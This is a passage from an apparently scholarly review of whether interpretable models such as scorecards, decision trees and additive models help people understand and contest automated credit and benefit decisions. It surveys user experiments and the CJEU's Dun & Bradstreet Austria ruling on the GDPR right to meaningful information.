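In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) distinguish a model that can be explained from one that somebody has explained. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in a particular language, for a particular audience and purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose.

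They then propose a test for inherent explainability. An analyst divides the model into parts and writes a claim about what each part does, with evidence that the claim is true of the model. The analyst also writes claims about how the parts combine, again with evidence. A model passes if four conditions hold:

- Every claim about a part has valid evidence.
- The claims cover every part of the model.
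- Every combination of parts has a valid claim explaining it.
- A final claim covers the whole model, from its inputs to its output.

Passing the test is sufficient for a model to be inherently explainable, but Merry and colleagues do not say it is necessary. A model that could pass remains unexplained until somebody carries out the test.

They apply the test to linear regression, which has the form y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Each claim about a part is that one unit of input xᵢ adds βᵢ to the output. A model with five inputs needs five such claims, plus one that the contributions add up. Most people could take in an account of that length, and Merry and colleagues conclude that the model is explainable.

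When a model has 10,000 inputs, an analyst can still write a true claim about each one, but explaining how they combine is difficult. Saying that all 10,000 contributions add up is accurate but doesn't help anyone see why the model made a particular prediction. The analyst could group the inputs, for example into demographic facts, laboratory results and medicines, and explain each group before combining them. This won't work if the inputs have no meaningful groups, as can happen when a program generates them automatically.

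The four formal conditions do not rule out the large regression by themselves. Merry and colleagues admit that the single claim about 10,000 contributions meets them. They reject the claim because most audiences would learn nothing from it, so the regression fails only their definition of an explanation. Similarly, a claim about a decision tree that repeats all five conditions on the tic-tac-toe path would count as valid, although three of the five are unnecessary.

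Merry and colleagues' main example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over five years. It has 12 inputs and three terms that combine inputs. The explanation consists of 12 claims about inputs, four about groups of inputs and one about the whole. One claim is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. They drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications.

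They wrote their explanation of PREDICT for academics with experience of predictive models. By their own definitions, the model has therefore been explained to that audience, but not yet to a patient deciding whether to take medication. They say a model's builders must check that an explanation works for the patient's purpose. The same distinction applies to lending. A scorecard may be explainable to a borrower, but publishing it doesn't mean anyone has explained it to her.

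Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* treats interpretability as a property of an explanation rather than of a system. In this sense, a bank may use a simple scorecard and still send a refusal letter that isn't interpretable.

Merry and colleagues' test requires evidence that each claim is true of the model. The evidence does not have to show that the model is right about the world, and they do not offer the test as a way to justify decisions. They write that a model "can be inherently explainable but wrong".

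### Which questions each position can answer

The positions differ in which of the five questions about a decision they can answer for the affected person.

| Position | Which facts counted? | Why this outcome and not the other? | What would change it? | Are the data right? | Is the rule justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rule (Babic and Cohen) | Yes | Yes, after a calculation | Yes, if the rule stays the same | Only which entries to check | Only what there is to dispute |
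| Look for causes (Lipton; Zapata Gonzalez) | No | No | What would change the person's risk | No | Partly |
| Document the design (Selbst and Barocas) | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Add explanations to a readable model (Leblanc) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule stays the same | Only which entries to check | Partly, through fairness tests |
| Write and verify an account for an audience (Merry and colleagues) | Yes, if written for that person | Yes, if written for that person | Yes, if written for that person | No | No |

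The applicant could learn from the four-item scorecard that making fewer enquiries might get her the loan. She would need causal evidence to find out whether this would also make her a safer borrower. The bank's design records might show why the scorecard counts enquiries. If she still thought the penalty unfair, she would need someone with the power to change the decision.

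## Experiments with people who work with model predictions

A bank employee may have to explain a scorecard to a customer without understanding it. Researchers have tested how well people understand different kinds of model by asking questions with right answers, such as what a model will predict for a particular case. Most participants were people who might use a model at work, or online workers standing in for them. Simple models often helped participants predict the model's output, but sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

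### Trees and formulas compared with black boxes

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 168 people each. In the first, people who work in schools saw models that predict which students would fail and need tutoring. In the second, people who work in property saw models that predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors know which to inspect.

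Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula and cut-off. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some participants also got a SHAP chart for the random forest. Everyone saw how important each input was to the model as a whole. With each model, participants first predicted the output for one student or house. They then saw another case with its output and named the most important input.

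On the prediction question, neither study found a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. The test statistics imply that in each study 33 people were right about only one of their two models, 20 about one type and 13 about the other. If the two types were equally easy to predict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. However, the studies could easily have missed a modest difference, because each participant answered only one such question per model.

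The comparison also groups the black box with a SHAP chart and the black box without one as a single type. In the property study, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than the output of the black box without a chart, and they also did better with the tree than with the linear formula. Only the black box with a chart matched the tree. These results conflict with the paper's summary, which says that black boxes led to the best performance both with and without SHAP. In the schools study, none of the other displays differed significantly from the tree.

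Trees did worst on the question about the most important input. These are the answers that people gave in the property study:

| Input chosen | Saw the tree | Saw the linear formula | Saw the black box alone | Saw the black box with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House grade | 20 | 71 | 45 | 75 |
| Living area | 30 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Size above ground | 24 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Living area of nearby houses | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
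| View rating | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 76 people who saw the tree, no more than 30 chose the same answer, so at least 46 were wrong. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the root of the tree, where the first question is, or one near the end of a branch, even though they had information about each input's importance. An input's overall importance depends on all the questions that use it, but the root is a tempting choice because every case passes through it.

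In the schools study, the right answer was the student's first-year grade, and 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree chose it, as did 72 of 77 with the linear formula, 60 of 69 with the black box alone and 87 of 91 with the SHAP chart. The paper reports no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on this question in either study, but that comparison combines the tree with the linear formula, and people did much better with the formula than with the tree.

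The question was confusing because it showed participants a single case but asked which input mattered most to the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the case instead. An applicant would usually want to know which input mattered most in their own case, but the root can be a poor answer to that question too. In the tic-tac-toe example, the root was one of the three unnecessary questions on the path. An employee who gives the root as the main reason for a refusal may be naming an input that made no difference.

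Participants in both studies rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the black boxes. In the schools study, those who felt confused were worse at predicting outputs, except when they had seen the black box without a chart. Bell and colleagues suspect that the trees and formulas overloaded some people with information. This is plausible, but people who find a task difficult may also report more confusion regardless of what they are shown. The participants also had nothing at stake, since the teachers didn't know the students and couldn't affect what happened to them.

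The researchers' best interpretable model was right in about 88% of cases in each study, compared with 89% for their best black box. But assessors can inspect only a quarter of houses, and the gap was wider among the quarter that each model ranked highest. There, the interpretable model was right about 78% of the time and the black box about 85%.

### Working through a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 online participants run a model themselves, whereas Bell and colleagues' participants could guess the output without calculating. People traced a path through a decision tree, or filled in a worksheet for the arithmetic of a logistic regression or a small neural network. They then worked out what the model would output if one input changed slightly. They did better with the trees and regressions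 than with the networks.

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how a different entry would have changed it. The experiment suggests that a lawyer could do this with a small model and clear instructions. But the inputs in the experiment were named only with letters, so a participant could complete the worksheet perfectly without knowing why the model multiplied one input by 0.2. The researchers treat being able to do these tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable.

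Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. That number depends on the case as well as the model. In an example tree from Slack and colleagues, one case takes 17 operations and another takes 32, because its path is twice as deep. A bank could therefore find the same tree easy to explain to one applicant and hard to explain to another.

Making rules more complex may slow people down more than it reduces their accuracy. The experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the length of sets of if-then rules, the number of new terms the rules defined and how often conditions recurred. According to Slack and colleagues' summary of this research, 900 people took longer with more complex rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy.

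Showing people a longer formula can be worse than showing them none. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate New York apartment prices. The simpler version of the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. The longer version uses eight inputs and is about as accurate. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the model's estimates. Both versions gave the same estimate for each ordinary apartment in the test.

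The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model, and the others guessed each of the model's estimates before seeing it. Those who saw the two-input formula came closest, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same pattern. The arithmetic is one likely reason. The eight-input formula also subtracted money for each additional room, because the number of rooms overlaps with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this may have confused people or looked like an error.

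### Rules and weights in newer work

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) suggests that neither decision trees nor linear formulas are easier to use in general. In its experiment, 340 online participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. They saw a small decision tree, a list of weights to multiply and add up, or a mixture of the two. The trees and weights imitated the network and agreed with it on 90% of the test cases, so someone who applied them perfectly would score 90%.

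With the tree in view, participants predicted 79% of the mushroom cases and 75% of the wine cases correctly. When they worked from memory, they scored 64% on both. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. On mushrooms, people looking at the tree did better than people looking at the weights (79% to 66%), but on wine, people remembering the weights did better than people remembering the tree (72% to 64%). Rawshan and colleagues think the tree did well on mushrooms partly because the effects of the inputs are less linear there, and partly because that tree was slightly smaller.

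These scores come only from people who passed a simple comprehension test of the display. The researchers excluded another 300 who failed it, nearly half of those who tried it. A bank can't exclude employees or customers like this, so the results probably overstate how well an ordinary group would do. Those who passed did about as well with a three-level tree as with a two-level one, and with six weights as with three. This doesn't contradict the poor results for the eight-input price formula, because the range of sizes here was narrower.

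Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using the displays. Some students who saw the model's weights multiplied only the larger numbers and estimated whether the total was above or below zero, the cut-off. One said that the exact arithmetic was too complicated, so it was hard to decide when the total was close to zero. Rough arithmetic is therefore least reliable for borderline applicants, whose results could most easily have been different.

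Participants also had to change one input so that the network would give the other output. They did much worse on this task, which resembles asking what a refused applicant could change. On the wine data, they succeeded 27% of the time with the tree and 44% with the weights. On the mushroom data, success rates did not differ significantly between the displays.

Some students in the earlier interviews moved an input past the threshold in the tree's first question, while others looked at the last question on the path. Another common approach was to repeat a change from an earlier case, which was quick but often wrong because the new case was different. Using a computer simulation of their participants, Rawshan and colleagues estimated that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of cases.

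The 27% success rate probably understates how often people would succeed if a bank made decisions with the tree itself. In the experiment, a change could be right according to the tree and still fail because the network predicted a different outcome. But people would have to search the tree for a change that works, since crossing one threshold can lead to another branch with the same outcome. Slack and colleagues' "what if" task was easier because the researchers supplied the change and participants only had to work out its effect.

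### What a correct prediction can miss

Participants in Bell and colleagues' studies may have predicted outputs correctly without understanding much about the model. A teacher who knows that the first-year grade matters most can guess that the model will flag a student with very low grades, without knowing how the model treats absences or what would have changed the result. This could explain why a black box with a list of important inputs did as well as a tree in the schools study, even though networks did worse than trees when people had to do the calculations.

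*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides direct evidence that people can predict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. Participants predicted how a simulated AI system would classify charts. The system used only the peaks and troughs in one region of each chart. Some participants predicted its decisions accurately but described its rule wrongly. Similarly, a bank employee could learn which applicants a model tends to refuse and still give one of them the wrong reason for the refusal.

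When explanations were less correct, people did not always get worse at predicting the system's decisions, but fewer of them stated the right rule. Faithfulness is the main advantage Rudin claims for interpretable models, and a test in which people only predict outputs may fail to detect it.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

Rudin's engineers in New York could read their models and correct the data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a visible formula helps people catch mistakes, using a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The simpler formula valued it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the strange layout. The researchers invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but the estimate was clearly too high.

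People who saw a formula stayed closer to the excessive estimate than people who saw only the estimate. The same thing happened in the second experiment. In the third, 1,000 participants gave their own price for each apartment before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. Forming an opinion first may have drawn their attention to the bathrooms.

The fourth experiment tested that explanation on 800 people. Half of them saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who did not see the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the estimate less than those who did not. Among people who saw the message, there was no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the numbers in the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment. The experiment supports this, although it tested a remedy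 and did not measure what people were looking at.

Seeing the formula didn't help people use good estimates either. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-input formula no more closely than an eight-input model whose workings they couldn't see. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's estimates. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the two-input formula, but they didn't follow it more closely.

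However, the researchers had found the flaw in advance by reading the formula. They could see from the weight on bathrooms that the model would overvalue an apartment with too many, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. This supports the sellers' claim that an organisation can inspect an interpretable model. But the same formula hindered people who were handling one case after another. An applicant with unusual circumstances also depends on an employee noticing them, and a page of points might make that less likely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could flag unusual cases, or that staff could make their own estimate before they see the model's.

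Their experiments used one kind of model and one topic, and the participants were not property professionals. But other research has also found that extra information about a model doesn't reliably improve decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) had 300 online workers predict either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some received a black box's prediction, and others also received a short rule explaining it. Adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy in either task. Since these were post-hoc rules, we can't infer from this result how people would use a model that itself consisted of rules.

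Fewer inputs may not help people judge a model's quality, even if they help people predict its output. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment in which people used explanations to decide which model was more accurate. The number of inputs had no detectable effect on their success, but the simplest explanation method, a form of linear regression, worked best.

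### Data scientists and the charts of additive models

Users of an additive model interpret charts instead of a formula or a path. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000. Six of them used InterpretML's additive model, and five used SHAP charts for a black-box model made of many decision trees. All but one of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which distributes InterpretML.

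The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the chart for age. Only four of the 11 data scientists identified this problem. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and didn't know what caused it, but still concluded that it "makes sense". The researchers had also entered federal employees under three different labels, and only one participant noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems.

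Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about the same models, asking questions such as which input was the third most important. People with the additive model answered more accurately than people with SHAP charts and found the task less demanding. This is evidence for additive models, though the two groups saw different underlying models as well as different charts.

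In the same survey, very few participants understood the scores on the charts, which show how far an input pushes the prediction up or down. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a chart for one person's prediction, and only 1.9% could do so on a chart for one input. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions. These figures combine the users of both tools, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes involved additive models.

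Someone can thus see which bar is longest without knowing what its length means. That may be enough to name the main reason for a refusal, provided the bank has chosen a sensible baseline, but not to tell the applicant how much a change would help. Someone who mistakes a contribution for a prediction could also tell an applicant that the model gave them a 40% risk when 0.4 was only the contribution from their debts.

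Kaur and colleagues showed some participants charts with the names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and those with the additive model were more sceptical than those with SHAP. But they rated the model no less ready for use than participants who saw the correct charts did. About two thirds of all survey participants thought the model was ready.

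The results may also depend on which additive model people see. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy, such as models of demand for hired bicycles, can have curves that look different, and proposes adjusting the model to the individual user. A bank could choose the curves that its staff read most accurately, but it would have to test them on those staff. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Most employees who explain refusals to customers lack this experience.

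## Experiments with people placed in the position of the person judged

Someone who is refused a loan has to work out what counted against them and whether the lender used wrong information, then decide whether to appeal, change something or give up. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with these tasks by showing people decisions about loans, university places and job prospects. They have measured whether participants can answer questions about the model correctly, whether they feel they understand it, and whether they think the decision is fair. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

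### Measured understanding and the feeling of understanding

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured how well people understood a model and how well they thought they understood it. They recruited 199 online workers, most of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The participants studied a model that sorted applicants to an American master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

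All participants dealt with the same interpretable model, a linear one with 15 attributes such as grades and test scores, and only the display varied. Some people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the total, while others saw only the attributes and the decision. Each display came in a fixed version and an adjustable one, which let people change an attribute and see its effect on the decision. A fifth group got only a list of the attributes. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, with questions such as which of two test scores an applicant should raise, and rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

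| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Decisions only, fixed | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Workings shown, fixed | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Decisions only, adjustable | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Workings shown, adjustable | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Trying out changes helped people more than seeing the workings, although it took about five minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report that seeing the workings added about one correct answer, but their figures imply that the comparison group included people who saw only the list. Compared with the matching display without the workings, the gain was about 0.8 of an answer in the fixed version and 0.6 in the adjustable one. With around 40 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. The most helpful feature in this experiment does not require an interpretable model, because a bank could also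 offer a what-if tool for a black box.

Seeing the model's workings made almost no difference to how well people thought they understood it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people aware of complexity they would otherwise have missed. None of the displays changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants said they would still want to present their case to a person.

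A quiz can test whether applicants know the right facts, but they may also need to put the reasons for a decision into words. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 30 people about the Austrian employment service's logistic regression, which is also an interpretable model. A flowchart showed how a fictional job-seeker called Hannah went from registration to being placed in a group with high, medium or low chances of finding work. It also showed that the model compared her with a standard group, young men with secondary education. All participants received the same information, either in writing, in conversation with a researcher, or on a web page with buttons to click.

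Participants then had to explain how the algorithm would treat another job-seeker and why it had rated a woman with caring duties differently from a similar man without them. The second question is contrastive, the kind Miller says people usually have in mind when they ask why.

Some participants answered well and related the model to what they knew about the job market, but others could not reconstruct it. A 24-year-old car mechanic who had read the text said, "they simply take the data and... I don't know how to explain it." The people who read the text had the most difficulty. But each group had only about ten people, and they couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas someone with a letter could.

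A much smaller study had a more positive result. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) gave 18 non-experts an interactive display of an interpretable causal model, and report that the participants easily understood how it worked.

### Judgements of fairness

People can understand a decision and still think it unfair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked about both, but used no model at all. They invented the decisions and wrote the explanations themselves. In one case, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium. The explanations took four forms:

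- how much each fact counted for or against the person
- how different each fact would have had to be to change the result
- a similar customer from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income

In the first online experiment, 325 people judged 12 cases. Each person saw only one type of explanation, or none, and the type made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw all four types applied to the same person. They rated decisions explained by describing a similar customer as less fair than decisions explained by stating what would have changed the result. Most refused applicants get one letter from one lender, so their situation is closer to the first experiment.

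Participants' ratings of how well they understood the process were only moderately correlated with their ratings of its fairness (0.40, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match). Thinking the process fair was more strongly correlated with thinking the person deserved the outcome (0.69).

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while they read the cases. One of them thought the "minus 7" an applicant received for existing debts was out of proportion. Another understood each item but not how the items combined. People could react to a scorecard in the same ways, since it also shows points without a justification for them.

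More information can make people feel better informed even when the model is a black box. *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) collected 397 responses to decisions by a random forest. Participants read about two people who were refused a home loan. One group learned only that the lender had refused. A second group also saw the model's 11 inputs and the applicant's values for them, and a third also saw the inputs ranked by importance. A fourth group saw all of this plus three changes, each of which would have led to approval.

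The researchers measured "informational fairness", or whether people think they have received adequate information about a decision. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.71 in the first group to 2.93, 3.30 and 3.68 in the others. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness rose less, from 3.01 to 3.51.

These scores don't show whether participants understood the model, because the study didn't test their understanding. The questionnaire from the group's earlier *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) includes "I understand the process by which the decision was made" among the statements used to measure informational fairness. A higher score can therefore mean that people feel they understand, that they think the lender has told them enough, or both. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that they did not compare a good system with a bad one,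 so they can't tell whether people were right to trust the system more.

Participants' comments provide some indirect support for interpretable models. Several wanted to know whether a fact, such as being married, had helped or hurt the applicant. With a random forest there may be no general answer, because the effect can depend on the other inputs. In a linear model, each input always pushes the score in the same direction, and Schoeffer and colleagues suggest such models as a possible remedy. They did not test whether applicants would find linear models clearer.

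### Finding an error and contesting the decision

The largest experiment of this kind tested whether people could spot a wrong decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants. For each application, participants saw the applicant's details and the decision, and chose whether to accept or challenge it. They earned money for correct answers.

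The model was a small decision tree, so it was interpretable. Everyone saw the same five decisions, of which two were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. Another was based on a real debt-collection account and did not factor in the applicant's £180,000 income or low use of credit. The third did not factor in an applicant's £280,000 income.

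Participants received one of four explanations:

- **Data:** all the data available to the algorithm, including items it ignored, with their sources and the averages for past applicants
- **Inputs used:** only the inputs that the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effects
- **Combination:** the inputs used, with their importance, direction, sources and averages
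- **Combination and rule:** the same, plus the exact rule that produced the decision

The table shows the share of people in each group who succeeded at a task or agreed with a statement. The figures may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Outcome | Data | Inputs used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false debt record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
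| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which input mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Knew how the lender used the algorithm | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of showing the rule, which made people worse at challenging all three wrongful refusals. The drop was largest, at 12 percentage points, when the algorithm relied on a single input. People who saw the rule were still more likely than the data group to say they had enough information and could challenge errors. An organisation that only asked customers whether they had enough information would therefore have chosen the explanation that left them worst at judging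 the decisions overall.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have missed errors because they had more to read, or because the rule led them to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of whether it was a good rule. The second explanation fits the results better, since the rule did little harm when the error was in the data. It is also similar to what happened in the earlier experiment, where a visible formula seemed to distract people from an apartment's strange layout.

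The rule also seems to have misled people about who made the decision. The algorithm flagged risky applications for a person to review. When asked how it was used, about a third of people who saw the rule chose the correct answer, compared with 45% of those who saw the same explanation without it. Someone who thinks a fixed rule made the decision may see little point in appealing.

One objection is that two of the three "errors" are debatable. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if it differed from their own prediction about whether the applicant would miss a payment. A lender might reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt-collection account whatever they earn, so a participant who accepted that refusal may have understood the rule and agreed with it. The false debt record was the only error participants could check directly, and over 90% of every group challenged it. To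 spot it, they needed to see the data on file, and the rule did not help.

Clicking a button to challenge a decision is also much easier than appealing. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes contesting a decision as disagreeing about the facts. A refused applicant maintains that she would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence that should change the lender's mind. A correction to her file can be such evidence if it would reverse the decision. The paper argues that several popular explanation methods, including lists of changes that would lead to approval, provide little evidence of this kind.

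That seems right for the high earner in the experiment. The rule shows that the algorithm ignored the applicant's income, but to win an appeal, the applicant would need evidence that people with high incomes and a debt-collection account usually repay. A refused applicant doesn't have the lender's records. An applicant who sees the rule can at least point out that it omits income, though most participants in the last group did not.

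People in an interview study, *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), saw explanations as the basis for an appeal. One said that an explanation might also persuade someone that they had no reason to appeal. A useful test would check whether people appeal when they have grounds to and accept the decision when they don't. Belton's team ran a simplified version of this test, in which only one refusal was correct. About 94% of participants accepted it.

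In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) observe that most studies consider explanations separately from the right to contest a decision. They argue that people who want to contest a decision also need to know why the organisation built and adopted the system. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), few researchers have specified what an explanation must do to make contesting possible.

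### Choosing a useful change

An applicant who accepts a refusal may still want to know how to get a different result next time. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested whether people can work this out from an interpretable model by asking 100 American adults to advise a relative applying to college. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weights in a model that adds up scores for parts of the application. They had ten hours to divide between two parts, the résumé and the cover letter, or among four, which also included an interview and a LinkedIn profile.

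Each of the first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each further hour by 1 point. The best plan therefore depended on both the weights and the diminishing returns on time. When the résumé counted for much more than the cover letter, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter.

| Parts of the application | Weights | People who found the best plan |
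|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

People usually spread their time too evenly. With four unequal parts, they spent on average about four hours too little on the interview. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which counted so little that any time on it was wasted. They may have misjudged its importance or disliked leaving any part untouched.

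A real borrower has a harder task in some ways, because nobody tells her how many points an hour of effort will earn. But she only needs a plan that gets her past the cut-off, not the best possible one. Some of the plans that Ebrahimi and colleagues counted as mistakes might have been good enough for admission.

Software can do the calculation instead. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches an additive model for changes that would get a rejected loan applicant approved. The applicant can specify which inputs are hard to change and what range of values is acceptable, then compare the plans. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that people who tried the tool liked asking what-if questions, but that the tool's openness sometimes confused them when a plan was counterintuitive.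 The bumps and dips in an additive model's curves can easily produce such plans.

Advice can also fail because the explanation leaves out a reason, like the clause the lender in Rudin's example never mentioned. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of refused requests, including applications for benefits under American federal eligibility rules. It warns that a claimant who is refused again loses time and benefits, and recommends giving every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one. However, the readers in its study were language models, so it does not show what a claimant would do.

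### People with something at stake

Few studies use both an interpretable model and participants who have something to lose. The main experiments each used one model or none, so they cannot show whether the people affected understand interpretable models better than black boxes.

| Study | Model | Interpretable? | Whose case people considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | None | – | Fictional customers |
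| Cheng and colleagues | Linear model | Yes | Fictional students |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Random forest | No | Other loan applicants |
| Schmude and colleagues | Logistic regression | Yes | Other job-seekers |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Weighted sum | Yes | An imagined relative |
| Belton and colleagues | Decision tree | Yes | Their own, in imagination |

None of these participants had just been refused a loan or lost a benefit. People in that situation might read the explanation more carefully than paid participants do, or might be too upset or busy to read it at all. They would also know things about their own lives that an invented profile leaves out, which could help them notice mistakes.

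Schmude and colleagues came closest to combining the two conditions, because five of their 30 participants were looking for work. Those five tended to respond with sympathy for the people the system rated, while participants who had never dealt with the employment service discussed the system more as a policy. This might be because at least three of the job-seekers heard the explanation in conversation, which also encouraged personal responses from other participants.

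One of the job-seekers, aged 51, considered the case of a 49-year-old man whom the algorithm had rated as having low chances. Under the system's rules, people over 50 received extra support whatever their score. He said, "I see him almost like me," and thought the man should already count as over 50. He could dispute the age rule without understanding the regression.

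## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

European and American law both give people a right to some explanation when a lender refuses them credit. These laws set requirements for what the person receives, so a lender does not meet them merely by choosing an interpretable model or disclosing its scorecard.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the rights of a customer identified as CK. A phone company had refused her a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

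The GDPR entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK asked for this information, and Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because of its trade secrets. It had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

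A simple explanation is no help if it describes a different calculation from the one that produced the decision. The explanation in this case described a rule that weights everything equally, which is about as simple as a rule can be, but it seemed to be untrue. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

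Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more after the 2019 ruling, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed what she should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
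- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different entries earn the same value

This almost describes a scorecard with one person's points filled in. The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the company had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after her own score, so that she could check the information. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion advising the CJEU's judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases.

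The Vienna court then referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether CK had to be able to check its accuracy and use it to contest the decision. It also asked what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the company must say

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The judges reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and give their point of view. People cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

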